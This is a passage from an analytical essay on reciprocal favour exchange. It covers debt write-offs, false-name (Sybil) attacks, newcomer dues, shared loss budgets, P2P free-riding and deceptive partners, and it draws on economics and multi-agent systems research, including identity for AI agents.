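The experiments with cumulative reciprocity showed that a count balance recovers from accidental refusals. But it can't recover from unnoticed favours. Suppose Alice and Bob each keep their own record and fail to notice 5% of the favours they receive. Every favour adds one to the giver's balance, but subtracts one from the receiver's only 95% of the time, so the sum of the two balances rises by 0.05 per favour on average. Neither balance can exceed the limit k, so the sum can't exceed 2k. With a limit of 10, the sum reaches 20 after about 400 favours. Alice and Bob then both believe they are ten favours ahead, and neither ever helps again.

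They can avoid this by writing off old debts. One favour changes hands per period, so the sum rises by 0.05 per period, and it will stop rising if each writes off one favour every 40 periods. A giver who writes off one favour every m periods does a non-reciprocator at most about

k + T/m

favours in T periods. With k = 10 and m = 40, that is 17 after 300 periods and 85 after 3,000. The total no longer has a ceiling, but the giver can restore one by also limiting how many favours it will ever write off for one partner.

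*Trading Favors* (Hauser and Hopenhayn, 2008) finds that payoffs can be considerably higher than under one-for-one exchange when debts gain or lose value over time and the amount owed for a favour depends on the balance. Its reason for forgiveness is different, because each player in its model can hide its opportunities to help.

Writing off favours to accommodate unequal needs can lead to large losses. To meet all of Alice's requests when p = 0.6, Bob would have to write off one favour every five periods, which would let a non-reciprocator take 200 favours over 1,000 periods. If Bob instead raises the limit only when Alice returns a favour, he gives her the same help without giving a non-reciprocator anything extra.

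### What to measure before setting a limit

To estimate p, an agent has to record the requests it refuses as well as the favours it does, because the limit keeps completed favours nearly balanced whatever the needs are. Detecting a difference in needs takes time. If needs are equal, Alice will make between 40 and 60 of the first 100 requests about 95% of the time, so 60 requests from her would be weak evidence that she needs more help. After 400 requests the corresponding range is 45% to 55%, and a share of 60% would be convincing. Recording why a partner didn't help is also useful, since a short illness calls for a temporary increase in the limit, while a lasting difference in needs calls for a different exchange rate.

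Honest partners can measure the rate of unnoticed favours more easily, by occasionally comparing records and adding their two balances. The sum should be zero, and any excess is the number of favours that the receiver failed to record. Dividing this by the total number of favours gives the error rate, which determines how often to write off a debt.

The best limit also depends on what share of partners are non-reciprocators and how long relationships last. Suppose everyone uses the same limit, honest partners have equal needs, and each relationship lasts 100 periods, with b = 3 and c = 1. The limit that minimises a giver's expected loss per partner, from refused favours and non-reciprocators combined, is 15 if one partner in five is a non-reciprocator, 7 if half are, and 2 if nine in ten are. In the first case, the exact limit matters little as long as it is not far too low. A giver loses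 less than 4.5 per partner on average with any limit from 10 to 20, but about 16 with a limit of 2.

However, an agent that always expects about 100 more periods has a discount factor of about 0.99, so it would not honour a limit above 5. A limit of 15 would require a discount factor of more than 0.998. In a group where most partners are honest, patience can therefore restrict the limit more than the risk of exploitation does.

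## Newcomers and partners who change identity

A limit for each partner caps the total loss only if something also caps the number of partners. If one agent runs m names and the giver lets each name reach a count balance of k, the agent can take

m × k

favours. With k = 2, a thousand names take 2,000 favours, although no single name ever exceeds the limit. The names needn't all exist at once. A non-reciprocator can use one up, drop it and come back as a stranger with a balance of zero. Starting small makes each name less costly to the giver, but the total still grows with the number of names.

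People have been changing names in this way since the early internet. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, retell the story of a woman who invented troubles to win sympathy in an online group for people with eating disorders. When the group found out, it expelled her, and she moved on to other groups with new stories. After a similar deception in a group for parents of premature babies, members agreed to let a coordinator check that they really were parents of premature babies. The suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

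### Credit for strangers

The simplest defence is to give strangers no credit, so a newcomer has to help first. An agent then gains nothing by using a false name, but two agents who both follow this rule never start exchanging favours.

A giver could instead lower the limit with each stranger who has not yet returned anything. If the first such stranger gets a limit of 2 favours, the next 1, the next half a favour and so on, together they can never take as much as 4. Half a favour is one that takes half as much from the giver. When a stranger repays, its place in the sequence goes to the next stranger. If the limit for the nth stranger is 2/n, the limits shrink more slowly and the total grows without bound, but a thousand strangers can take only about 15 favours and a million about 29.

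Another option is a single budget for all debts, which the giver tops up from its past gains. Let D be the sum of what every name in debt has cost the giver on balance, and let A be the sum of its gains from every name that has left it better off. The giver's overall position is A − D. It chooses a stake B that it is willing to lose and a share s of its gains, between 0 and 1, and does a favour only if afterwards

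D ≤ B + sA.

This holds at the start, when D and A are both zero. A favour received can only lower D or raise A, so it can't break the condition, and the giver checks the condition before doing any favour itself. It therefore always holds, and

A − D ≥ (1 − s)A − B ≥ −B.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of names an attacker uses. Suppose B is 10, s is 10% and the giver is 500 ahead with its established partners. Debts can then reach 60, so the giver keeps at least 440 as long as it holds on to the 500. D has to include the debts of established partners as well as those of strangers. Otherwise an attacker could return one favour under each name so that the name no longer counted as a stranger, and then run up a debt outside the budget.

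The table shows what happens if a thousand false names arrive before an honest newcomer and each favour uses 1 unit of the shared budget of 60.

| Rule for strangers | Favours the false names take | What the honest newcomer can get |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 2 each | 2,000 | 2 |
| No credit | 0 | Nothing until it has helped |
| Limit halves each time | Under 4 | Almost nothing |
| Limit of 2/n | About 15 | 0.002 |
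| Shared budget, at most 2 each | 60 | Nothing until the budget recovers |

Each rule that protects the giver puts newcomers at a disadvantage. If ten honest newcomers and a thousand false names apply at the same time, and the giver picks among them at random, the budget covers 30 applicants and reaches an honest one less than a third of the time. The budget recovers as partners return favours. With b = 3 and c = 1, a partner who exchanges favours for a hundred rounds brings the giver 200, which adds 20 to the budget and covers ten more false names. If false names outnumber such partners by more than ten to one, the budget runs out and the giver deals only with partners it already knows. An attacker whose only aim was to cut a giver off from new partners would need very few resources to do this.

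The remaining option is to charge newcomers an entry fee. An agent can use a false name with a limit of 2 to take favours worth 6, so a fee above 6 removes the motive for creating the name. If the giver receives the fee, a fee of 2 covers its loss. An honest newcomer who gains 2 from each round of mutual help earns back a fee of 6 in three rounds, but someone who needs only one or two favours would stay away.

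### Why newcomers have to pay something

Friedman and Resnick prove that, under fairly general conditions, no rule can spare honest newcomers this loss. In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs each period and play what is effectively the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. A fraction α of the players leaves after each period, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the full history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

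If players couldn't change names, they could all help each other and refuse only those who misbehaved in the last period. If they can change names freely, a player can refuse to help, save 1, and return as a newcomer whom everyone trusts. Players can prevent this without penalising newcomers if they all refuse to help forever once anybody refuses. But then a single malicious player or one accidental refusal would end cooperation for good.

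Friedman and Resnick's alternative is for newcomers to pay dues. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer helps, and the established player refuses with probability q. The refusal costs the newcomer 2 and gains the established player 1. Anyone who cheats and returns under a new name has to pay these dues, and also misses the chance to collect them from others. Its payoff in the next period is therefore lower by (2 − α)q on average. It is still in the game with probability 1 − α, so cheating doesn't pay if

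(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1.

If a fraction α = 0.1 of the players leave each period, established players have to refuse to help newcomers about 58% of the time. The average payoff is then 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 95% of what full cooperation would bring. Over a lifetime, each player loses only about half of what it gains from one round of mutual help. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes. Starting small does somewhat worse, because low stakes forgo gains that dues would transfer to another player.

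Real communities impose dues on newcomers in various forms, such as making them go first in a trade. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. Among people who traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to mail a card first. Having the newcomer go first also removes the deadlock between two agents who give no credit, as long as one of them is established, because both know who has to begin.

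An explicit entry fee gives the same incentive, but Friedman and Resnick give an example in which no single fee works for both rich and poor players. Players stay for ten periods on average, and rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. The fee has to be around 100 to deter a rich player from cheating, but a poor player expects to gain only 10 from taking part and so would be excluded by a fee that high.

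They propose a better solution, a certificate that each person can get only once for each community. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity and signs a new pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary therefore knows who has a certificate but not which pseudonym belongs to whom. Players then refuse anyone without a certificate, and honest newcomers no longer owe dues. It is difficult to make sure that nobody gets two certificates. Ford and Strauss (2008) suggested handing out such pseudonyms at parties held in person, since nobody can be physically present twice at the same time.

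All these results concern partners who respond to incentives. A partner who doesn't care about its own payoff could take a new name every period, and established players would still help it about 42% of the time, however long this continued. Dues make changing names unprofitable, but only a budget limits how much established players can lose to such a partner.

### Records that partners can erase or forge

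Friedman and Resnick assume that nobody can tamper with a name's history. In *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) study what happens when players can. As in Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet at random in a large population, but each sees only a record of the current partner's past actions, without the circumstances. They look for strict equilibria, in which every player has exactly one best action in each situation.

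When players exchange pure favours, as in the donation game, the only strict equilibrium is for everyone to refuse, even if the records are completely reliable. Refusing saves c whatever the partner does, and it affects the player's own record in the same way with every partner, because the record doesn't show whom the player refused. So if helping is the best choice with one partner, it is the best choice with all of them, and nobody's help depends on the partner's record. A good record then earns nothing, so players have no reason to help.

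Friedman and Resnick avoid this result because their histories show both sides of each meeting, so a player can refuse to cooperate with a cheat without being mistaken for one. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020), a later manuscript, similarly shows that records which depend on both players' actions can support a far wider range of behaviour than records of only the player's own actions.

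One-sided records can still work if helping a partner who refuses brings a larger loss than it does in the donation game. With payoffs scaled to 1 for mutual help and 0 for mutual refusal, let g be the extra gain from refusing a partner who helps, and l the loss from helping a partner who refuses. In the donation game both equal c/(b − c), which is 0.5 when b = 3 and c = 1. Clark and colleagues find that cooperation can be nearly complete if players live long, records contain few errors, and l is greater than g(1 + g), which is 0.75 when g is 0.5.

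The rule that achieves this depends on how many times each player has refused to help. Players with few refusals help anyone whose count is below a final threshold, and players who reach that threshold never help again. Players just below the threshold help everyone, even partners who have reached it and refuse them. Without this middle group, punishment could spread, because each player who refuses a cheat adds a refusal to its own record, which leads others to refuse it.

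The count includes only refusals because players may be able to forge records. If a player can invent past meetings in which it helped, a long record of helping is not evidence of good behaviour. It is harder to benefit from faking refusals, as long as having more of them never improves a player's treatment.

Letting players erase entries from their records harms cooperation more than letting them forge entries. A player who can delete an entry after seeing it gains by refusing to cooperate now and loses nothing later, so no cooperation survives in strict equilibrium, whatever records of this kind the population keeps. Clark and colleagues note that this is a greater power than taking a new name, because a player who takes a new name also loses any good record. Private balances have an advantage here because the giver keeps the record, so a partner can't delete single entries and can escape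 a debt only by starting again as a stranger.

### Giving strangers what would go to waste

A giver can be more generous with things it isn't using. OurGrid, a Brazilian project for sharing idle computer processors, relied on this in its Network of Favors scheme. *Discouraging Free Riding in a Peer-to-Peer CPU-Sharing Grid*, by Andrade, Brasileiro and colleagues, describes how each computer keeps a private balance for every other computer, equal to the value of the work it has received from that computer minus the value of the work it has done for it. When several computers ask for an idle processor, the one with the highest balance gets it.

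Under the plain balance, a non-reciprocator can overtake a loyal partner by changing its name. If a computer has received 20 units of work from a partner and done 22 in return, the partner's balance is −2, so a stranger, at zero, would come first. To prevent this, Andrade and colleagues kept the balance from falling below zero, so a new name is never better than a bad record. They then added the logarithm of the work received, which raises the loyal partner's balance in this example to about 1 and puts it ahead of the stranger.

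They tested the scheme in simulations with 100 computers. In each turn, a computer needed processors with a fixed probability, usually one half. If it didn't need them, a reciprocator gave all its capacity to one of the computers asking, while a non-reciprocator gave nothing. With the plain balance and fixed names, the non-reciprocators' share of the donated capacity fell almost to nothing. When non-reciprocators changed names every turn, their share rose to about their share of the population, so the balances were no better than choosing at random. With the floor at zero, it stayed below a third of their share of the population after the first hundred turns, which meant less than 17% of the capacity when half the computers were non-reciprocators.

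This is low enough to make contributing worthwhile. If a fraction f of the computers are non-reciprocators and a donation reaches one of them with probability ε, Andrade and colleagues show that contributors do better on average when

ε < (1 − c/b)f.

With b = 3, c = 1 and f = 0.5, the threshold is 33%. In further simulations, Andrade, Mowbray and colleagues (2004) found that a very simple local scheme discouraged non-reciprocators nearly as well as an ideal reputation system.

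But the Network of Favors doesn't cap what anyone can take. A computer with idle processors lends them to whoever asks, so if only non-reciprocators are asking, they get everything. This does little harm, because the giver loses almost nothing by lending idle processors and can stop a guest's work the moment it needs them back. The same rule would badly hurt people giving favours that take time and effort, such as lifts to the airport.

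It also doesn't guarantee each contributor a fair return, although contributors in the simulations received about as much as they gave. A contributor could improve its ratio by withholding idle machines, but then useful requests would go unmet. *Conciliando satisfação e paridade para promover reciprocidade em federações de provedores* (Falcão, 2018), a thesis on groups of cloud-computing providers, addresses how to reconcile satisfaction with parity.

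Andrade and colleagues warned that their scheme needs time to identify peers that don't reciprocate, so it might not suit a network with as many newcomers as BitTorrent, the file-sharing system. BitTorrent instead reserves part of each computer's capacity for strangers. A standard client sends data mostly to the few peers that send it the most, but it keeps one slot for a randomly chosen peer, which it changes every 30 seconds. Like a shared budget, this slot limits what an attacker can take from any one computer, however many names they use, but it caps the loss per second rather than the total.

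Peers that do not reciprocate can, however, take a little from many computers. If the random slot is a quarter of each peer's capacity and rotates among 50 neighbours, a non-reciprocator gets an average of half a per cent of each peer's capacity. By connecting to 200 peers, it gets as much as one peer can send. Thomas Locher and colleagues built a client called BitThief on this principle, and reported in *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap* (2006) that it could download whole files without uploading any real data. In *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* (2007), Michael Piatek and colleagues described a client that gave each partner only as much as was needed to keep it sending, and used the capacity this saved to attract more partners. The median gain in download speed was about 70%.

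### Sharing records of work

Newcomers would need less charity if they could point to work they had done for others. In a system with shared records, Alice might help Carol because Bob reports that Carol has worked for him. Such a system is open to abuse, since Carol may be Bob under another name.

Suppose Bob does ten units of work for Alice and then reports that three new names have each done ten units for him. A common way to score a name is by maximum flow, the largest amount of credit that could pass along the chain of reported work from that name to Alice. Bob's link to Alice carries ten, so each false name scores ten. The three can take about 30 units between them, and a thousand could take about 10,000. Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, prove that no scoring system can avoid this if it has two attractive features: agents never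 gain by misreporting their work, and a trusted agent can pass on trust to any number of others. (They also assume that scores don't depend on what agents are called or on agents who have done and received nothing.)

Limiting how much an agent can vouch for others solves most of the problem of false names. In one of Seuken and Parkes's designs, each unit of work that Alice does for someone because Bob vouched for them uses up one unit of Bob's ability to vouch. If Bob has earned ten units, his false names can together take about ten units of work. He can also spend his ten units under his own name, so he gets roughly double what he earned.

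Alice could prevent even this by also charging Bob's account for what she does for agents he vouches for. But then an honest Bob would lose by reporting that Carol had helped him, so he might keep quiet. Seuken and Parkes prove that no system can let trust pass to others, give agents no reason to misreport, and also rule out every gain from false names. Credit networks avoid this problem because an agent who vouches for a neighbour accepts the neighbour's debt as its own.

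An earlier version of the impossibility result contained an error. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that Seuken and Parkes's 2011 proof used an attack with a single false name and left out the work the attacker first had to do to earn trust. Once that work is counted, one false name gives only a limited return. The 2014 theorem counts the work and lets the number of false names grow, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

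Stannat and colleagues repaired the older result by adding a condition. If new names that Bob vouches for don't lower the scores of those he has already vouched for, he can multiply his return without limit. Maximum flow has this weakness. To resist such attacks, a system must meet two requirements. The combined score of all the names Bob vouches for must be no higher than one of them could get alone, and the scores along a chain of names vouching for each other must add up to a finite total. They note that many scores based on random walks through the network meet the first requirement, including the hitting time, the basis of *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* (Liu, Parkes and Seuken).

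This protection also disadvantages honest newcomers. If Bob vouches for ten real people, they have to share what one of them would have received alone. The guarantee is also weaker than a cap, because it only keeps the attacker's return within some finite multiple of the work it has done. A rule that let an attacker get back a hundred times what it put in would still satisfy the definition.

### Identity for AI agents

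An operator can copy an AI agent in seconds, so giving each copy its own identifier does not limit the number of names. Pseudonym parties do not help either, because a program cannot attend in person. To be effective, a giver's limit therefore has to apply to the person or company behind the agent. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending existing log-in standards so that an agent can carry proof of whom it acts for. The signed mandates in AP2, Google's payment protocol, likewise connect a purchase to a user.

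The copies then have to share one limit. If an operator has a limit of 10 and runs five agents, each can have a limit of 2, or they can draw on the 10 together. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol*, a technical proposal from March 2026, specifies a form of this in which a party delegates authority to others by splitting its budget among them, and can later take that authority back. It also lets a party replace its cryptographic key through an agreed succession, so that honest agents are not treated as newcomers again whenever they change keys.

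The proposal's scoring is less convincing. It calculates trust partly by maximum flow, which is described as resistant to false identities. But according to Stannat and colleagues' analysis, maximum flow on its own lets an attacker multiply its return by adding false identities. A giver using such scores would still want trust to be used up as others draw on it.

An attacker can also create many verified operators, though more slowly than it can create programs. If it registers 50 companies and a giver allows each up to 10 favours, it can take 500. With a stake of 10 and no past gains to draw on, the shared budget would limit the attacker to 10 favours in total.

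## Partners who misstate costs, needs or past help

A partner that keeps the same name for years can still lie about things the giver can't see. It can exaggerate what a favour cost it, claim to be unable to help, or ask for help it hardly needs. It can also lie about how other agents have behaved. A giver that tries to be fair is vulnerable to such lies, because it will want to give more to a friend who gave up a whole day than to one who gave up ten minutes, and to be patient with a friend who is ill.

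### What each lie does to the balance

Suppose Alice keeps a value balance for Bob with a limit of 2, and a favour normally costs 1 and is worth 3.

| Bob's lie | Effect on Alice's balance | What the lie can waste |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-minute job took him all day | None | Alice may stop asking for cheap, useful help |
| He is too ill to help | None, so she stops at the limit as usual | 2 for each favour he could have done |
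| He urgently needs a favour that is worth only 0.5 to him | Rises by 1 | 0.5, and Alice has less room for favours he really needs |
| Carol never repays | None | 2 for each favour that Alice and Carol would have exchanged |

Alice's record contains nothing that Bob told her, so his lies can't raise her loss since the start above 2. They can still waste a lot of useful help.

The guarantee fails if Alice credits Bob with what he says his favours cost him. Suppose he takes two favours, then does one worth 0.1 to her and says it cost him 10. Her recorded balance falls from 2 to −8, so he can take ten more favours before she stops. Each time he repeats this, she loses another 9.9. After 100 repetitions she has lost 992, although her recorded balance has never exceeded 2. If she instead recorded each favour at the 0.1 it is worth to her, Bob would have to do ten for each further favour from her.

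Alice can still use some of Bob's claims safely. Her loss stays within the limit as long as she never credits Bob with more than a favour was worth to her, because her record then never understates her loss. She can therefore lower his credit based on his claims, but not raise it. She can also use his claims to choose which favours to do. If she has room for one more favour and Bob has two requests, she loses nothing by believing him about which is more urgent.

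Bob can still deceive Alice when she records only her own costs and benefits. He might say that he put in a good word for her with her landlord, which she can't check. To keep the guarantee, she should credit only the benefits she can confirm. He might also describe a two-hour job as a five-minute one. If she can't stop halfway, her loss can exceed the limit by as much as she underestimated the cost. She then refuses further favours until her balance has recovered, so repeated underestimates don't add up, and her loss never exceeds the limit plus the largest single underestimate.

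Some false claims of need don't benefit the liar even if agents keep no balance of favours. *The case of the lying postman* (1993) analyses agents that negotiate over who will deliver which letters. If the road network has no loops, an agent never gains by inventing letters, and it can't gain from any combination of lies if every deal is all-or-nothing. However, an agent can gain by hiding letters in mixed deals, which involve chance.

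### Excuses that nobody can check

Economists have focused particularly on partners who falsely claim that they can't help. In 2001, Markus Möbius introduced an influential model in which two players get chances to help each other at random times, and only the player who gets a chance knows about it. Bob has no reason to help Alice if she never punishes him, but if she punishes him whenever he fails to help, she also punishes him when he had nothing to offer.

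Exchanging chips for favours rewards help, so nobody has to judge whether an excuse is true. According to Olszewski and Safronov, cooperation in Möbius's version breaks down once a player has issued a certain number of chips. In their own version, a player who has run out of chips can earn one back.

Chips keep both players honest only if each chip is worth between c and b. A player who could help would pretend otherwise if a chip were worth less than c, and a player in need wouldn't ask if it were worth more than b. In the earlier example with two chips per player, very patient players value each chip at between 1.4 and 2.6, which is within this range. If Bob falsely claims to be busy, he saves 1 but misses out on a chip worth at least 1.4. If he asks for a favour worth only 0.5 to him, he gives up a chip worth at least 1.4.

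The same idea can limit how often an adviser misleads a client. In an example from Olszewski and Safronov, an adviser always prefers the client to buy a risky asset, although the safe one is the right choice half the time. The client takes a chip from the adviser after each risky investment and gives one back after each safe investment. An adviser who recommends the risky asset every time runs out of chips, and the client then chooses the safe one whatever the adviser recommends.

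Olszewski and Safronov prove that two very patient players can achieve nearly full efficiency, but only when their positions are symmetric and each has just two possible private states, such as being able or unable to help. A player's state can carry over from one period to the next, but the conditions of the proof may not hold if states last a long time.

With more than two states, chips may not work as well. Suppose Bob's need can be slight, ordinary or desperate. He can only spend a chip or keep it, so if he spends one on both ordinary and desperate needs, Alice can't tell them apart. Olszewski and Safronov give an example with more than two states in which simple chips do no better than playing each round as if it were the only one. They also designed more complicated chip strategies that work for any number of states in a large class of two-player games.

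### Debts that shrink while nobody helps

Under simple chips, a debt stays the same until the debtor repays it. Hauser and Hopenhayn find that in the best arrangements in their model, the relative price of favours falls as a player's entitlement to future favours grows. The player who is behind also becomes better off during periods when nobody helps, so the partner gradually forgives part of the debt.

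Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell explain why forgiveness can encourage the player who is owed a favour to help again. In each period of their model, at most one player, Alice or Bob, receives a dollar, and only the recipient knows. Money sent to the other player grows on average but may be lost, and only the receiver knows whether it was. Bob can therefore hide his chances to help and deny that Alice's help did him any good.

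Suppose Bob owes Alice a favour and she receives a dollar. If the debt stayed the same, she could keep the dollar, say that she had received nothing, and wait for him to repay her. If the debt shrinks after every period in which nobody helps, she loses part of what he owes her by staying silent, so she has a reason to send him some of the dollar even though he is still in debt. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell show that this arrangement achieves a higher total payoff than waiting for each favour to be repaid before doing another.

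They also consider punishing both players when neither reports having a dollar. If such periods are rare, the players are seldom punished, and the threat gives them a strong reason to be honest. But if such periods are common and transfers often fail, this approach can't sustain any cooperation.

For many parameter values, the players do better still by showing full trust in the first period and exchanging favours after that. This is the opposite of Joel Watson's advice to start small, because these players know from the start that both are self-interested.

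All these results concern equilibria, in which Bob has no reason to lie if he wants the highest payoff and is patient enough. They give Alice no guarantee against an adversarial partner. Against such a partner, chips protect her no more than a count balance does.

Gradually reducing a debt removes even that cap, as writing off old debts does. If Alice uses a limit of 2 and reduces Bob's debt by 10% after each period in which nobody helps, Bob can take 39 favours in 300 periods and 376 in 3,000 without returning any. She would again need a separate limit on the total debt she forgives.

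### How people exchange favours when costs are private

Degan, Li and Xie (2024), in *Favor Exchange with Private Costs*, tested how well people exchange favours when they can't see each other's costs. They ran 16 laboratory sessions in Canada with 194 people, mostly undergraduates. In each round, both members of a pair decided whether to do a favour worth 10 points to the other. The favour cost the giver either 1 point or a high amount, which was 11 points in half the sessions and 15 in the others. Each player saw only their own cost.

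A favour at the high cost makes the pair worse off, so players should ideally help only when their cost is low. In each round, each player had a 45% chance of a low cost, but the two partners never had a low cost in the same round. After each round there was an 85% chance of another, so matches averaged about seven rounds. Players then got new partners, and a session had about 12 matches. In half the sessions, the screen also showed the balance of favours in large, coloured type. Players in the other sessions could work it out from the history.

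If both players always helped at the low cost and never at the high cost, each would average 4.05 points per round. This isn't an equilibrium, because a player can always pretend that a low cost was high. But two players who follow this rule only until one is two favours ahead can average 3.48 points, or 86% of the maximum, in equilibrium. When the high cost is 11, they can reach 98% if a player who is two favours behind has to help in the next round whatever the cost, because being forced to help at a cost of 11 wastes only 1 point, while missing a useful favour wastes 9.

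The participants fell well short of this, helping 54% of the time when their cost was low and 11% when it was high. Degan and colleagues report an average efficiency of 63%, but their scale sets zero at the worst possible behaviour, in which people help only when the cost is high. On that scale, two people who never help would score about 12% when the high cost is 11 and 40% when it is 15.

The share of the possible gains that players achieved is more informative. The table gives the shares implied by how often people helped, and the main strategies that Degan and colleagues estimated from the last five matches of each session. The strategy estimates don't add up to 100% because they leave out a minor strategy of taking turns.

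| High cost | Balance shown in large type | Never help | Help when cheap, without a tally | Help when cheap, up to a limit of 1 or 2 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 46% | 27% | 12% | 44% |
| 11 | No | 52% | 15% | 29% | 47% |
| 15 | Yes | 44% | 24% | 25% | 44% |
| 11 | Yes | 19% | 42% | 39% | 61% |

The players achieved about half of the possible gains. Showing players the balance raised the estimated use of limits by more than ten percentage points. It also improved efficiency when the high cost was 11, but had no statistically clear effect on how often individuals helped. Hardly anyone seemed to follow the rule of repaying at any cost, even where it was an equilibrium with a higher payoff. Degan and colleagues suggest that people accept rewarding a generous partner more readily than having to take a very costly action themselves.

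Many players who helped without keeping a tally must have met partners who never helped. They lost little, because the matches were short and some favours took only 1 point from the helper. Someone who helped whenever a favour took 1 point lost an average of about 3 points in a match with a non-reciprocator. Each of these favours was worth 10 points, so the experiment provides little evidence about favours worth barely more than the helper gives up.

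The experiment doesn't show how much of the lost half was due to private costs. Some people would probably have refused to help even if everyone could see the costs. Degan and colleagues note that in most experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where there are no private costs, never cooperating is the most common strategy.

To settle the question, researchers would have to run the same game with costs visible to both players. Helping whenever the cost is low would then be an equilibrium if the chance of another round was above about 20%, so players could in theory achieve all of the gains. The difference between the two versions would measure the loss caused by private costs. If people still achieved only half of the gains with visible costs, distrust or selfishness would be the main problem, and better ways of verifying costs wouldn't help much. Degan and colleagues mention a companion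 experiment that uses chips in the same game with both visible and private costs, which could help answer this. Repeating the comparison with longer matches and less valuable favours would show whether the answer also holds where a limit matters more.

### Lies about other agents

Sen suggested in 1996 that reciprocative agents could protect themselves by telling one another who refused to help. But selfish agents can also spread reports. Biswas, Sen and Debnath (2000) studied deception in *Limiting Deception in Groups of Social Agents*, and Sen (2002), in *Believing others*, tested several kinds of liar in his earlier package-delivery simulation.

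An agent that believes every report adds up the balances that all the others claim to have with the agent asking for help. It then uses the total in place of its own balance when deciding whether to help. Sen tested this against two kinds of lie:

- A lone liar slanders agents that have helped it. If Carol has saved it 5 units of work on balance, it reports a balance of −5.
- Colluding liars slander helpful agents in the same way, and report a balance of +10 for everyone else, including one another.

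He used 100 agents with 500 deliveries each, and made the reciprocative agents more willing to help strangers than in his earlier work.

| Whose reports reciprocative agents use | What selfish agents do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | Take help without lying | Selfish agents do better in every mix |
| Everyone's | Take help without lying | Selfish agents gain little |
| Everyone's | Slander helpful agents | Little effect until liars are about half of the group, when reciprocative agents stop helping one another |
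| Everyone's | Slander helpful agents and praise one another | Liars do better once they exceed about 20% of the group |
| Only those of agents that have helped them | Slander helpful agents and praise one another | Reciprocative agents do better |

A lone liar's slander cancels roughly one honest report, so slander works only when liars are about as numerous as honest agents. Praise is more powerful because it doesn't depend on real dealings. In a group of 20 colluding liars and 80 honest agents, each liar has 19 allies who together report a balance of +190 for it. The honest agents cancel this out only once each has lost about 2.4 units to that liar. At their most effective, colluding liars cut their own workload by about half, while the reciprocative agents did about 75% more work than if they had worked alone.

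In Sen's solution, which he calls learned trust, an agent uses reports only from agents with which it has a favourable balance. His liars never help anyone, so other agents ignore their reports, and the liars do no better than selfish agents that tell the truth. When half of the agents were colluding liars, the reciprocative agents finished their deliveries in about 1,630 units of time and the liars in about 1,944. An agent working alone would have needed about 2,000.

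Learned trust takes time to develop. With 100 agents, half of them liars, the liars stayed slightly ahead when each agent had only a few deliveries, but the reciprocative agents did better above about 100 deliveries. The liars also won in a group of 500 agents with 500 deliveries each, because each reciprocative agent lost a little to each of very many liars.

The rule also assumes that helpful agents tell the truth. Sen acknowledges that a helpful agent might slander a rival to keep a good partner for itself, and suggests learning about an agent's honesty and helpfulness separately. In *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, Yu and Singh (2003) modelled ways witnesses can mislead and studied how to detect those that do.

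A group of liars could also earn trust by having one member do a small favour. Suppose Bob has taken five favours from Alice and returned none. Under Sen's formula with the more generous setting, and with every favour costing 1, Alice would have about a 1 in 200 chance of granting his next request. If Bob's ally has done her one small favour and falsely reports a balance of +10 with Bob, her chance of agreeing rises to more than 99.9%. Sen's simulations don't include this attack.

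If Alice uses reports only to refuse help that her own balance with Bob would allow, false praise gains Bob nothing and her loss to him stays within the limit. Slander could still persuade her to refuse good partners, so she might occasionally do a small favour for someone with a bad reputation to find out whether the reports are true.

### Honest disagreement about fair terms

Two honest partners can still disagree about what counts as a fair exchange. If Alice accepts Bob's terms, she gives him and everyone else a reason to demand more. If she refuses to deal with him, both lose. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a compromise in which Alice accepts terms she considers unfair, but only if Bob also gets less than he would under terms she considers fair.

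In his example, two players can earn 12 each by cooperating or 8 each by refusing. Alice thinks 12 each is fair, but Bob thinks she should get 11 and he should get 13. She refuses his split but accepts 10 for herself and 11 for him. Both do better than with no deal, but Bob gets less than the 12 he would have earned by accepting Alice's view. If he demands even better terms, her next offer must give him less than 11.

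The same method works for favours. Suppose Alice and Bob each have 12 chances to help the other, and each favour costs the helper 1 and benefits the recipient by 3. Alice thinks a one-for-one exchange is fair, but Bob wants three favours for every two he does. If Alice fully accepted his terms, she would do 12 favours and he would do 8, so he would gain 28 instead of the 24 he would gain from a one-for-one exchange. She instead offers him his preferred ratio but does fewer favours.

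| Alice's offer | Favours she does | Favours he does | Her gain | His gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for one | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Three for two | 9 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| Two for one | 8 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One commenter on the proposal, Stuart, suggested that each player should get the share that the other considers fair for them. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice would get 11 and Bob 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But Bob would lose nothing by demanding more, because his share would depend only on Alice's view, whereas under Yudkowsky's rule each extra demand reduces his own payoff. Another commenter objected that a spiteful partner could reduce Alice's share without losing anything.

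Yudkowsky points out that Alice also has to consider what Bob can get elsewhere. If Bob can get another three favours from Carol for two of his own, he ends up with 12 favours for 8 after all. He then gains 28, so he is better off insisting on his terms with both of them.

The rule also requires Alice to know Bob's costs, which he may misstate. If each favour really costs him 2.5, he gains only 6 from exchanging 12 favours for 12, but would gain 12 from her offer of nine for six, so he would benefit from insisting. To prevent this for every cost up to 2.5, she could offer no more than three favours for two. Her own gain would then be 3 instead of 9, even if Bob's favours cost him only 1.

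## Budgets that limit what false claims can take from a group

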